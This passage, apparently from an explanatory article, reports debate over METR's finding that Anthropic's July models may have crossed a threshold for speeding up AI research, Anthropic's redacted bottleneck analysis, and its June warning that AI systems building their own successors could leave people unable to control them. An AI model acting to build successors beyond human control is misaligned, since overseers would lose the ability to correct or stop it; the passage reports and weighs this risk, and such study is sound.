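People who are less alarmed can point out that METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, even though it thought they might have crossed the threshold. Crossing it is a warning about speed and does not mean that a model is about to cause harm. Faster research could also produce better safeguards, as Anthropic's agents did when they reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models. Anthropic also let outsiders examine sensitive data and published unflattering findings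 about itself. Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of these reports at first but came to welcome them, because they include alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

Cotra worries more about what comes next. If faster research produces better AI researchers, which speed up research again, a projection that Cotra describes as naive leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra still considers METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version, so readers can't judge how thorough it was. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain the full report.

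In June, Anthropic warned that AI systems which build their own successors could leave people unable to control them, and said the world should keep open the option to slow or pause development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. If a pause works only when competitors join it, this position is consistent with Anthropic dropping its own pledge. Without an agreement among competitors, the decision stays largely inside the company. Under the policy, the chief executive and an appointed safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development continues. They need approval from the board and an oversight trust only when the case for continuing relies heavily on the risks that other companies already create.
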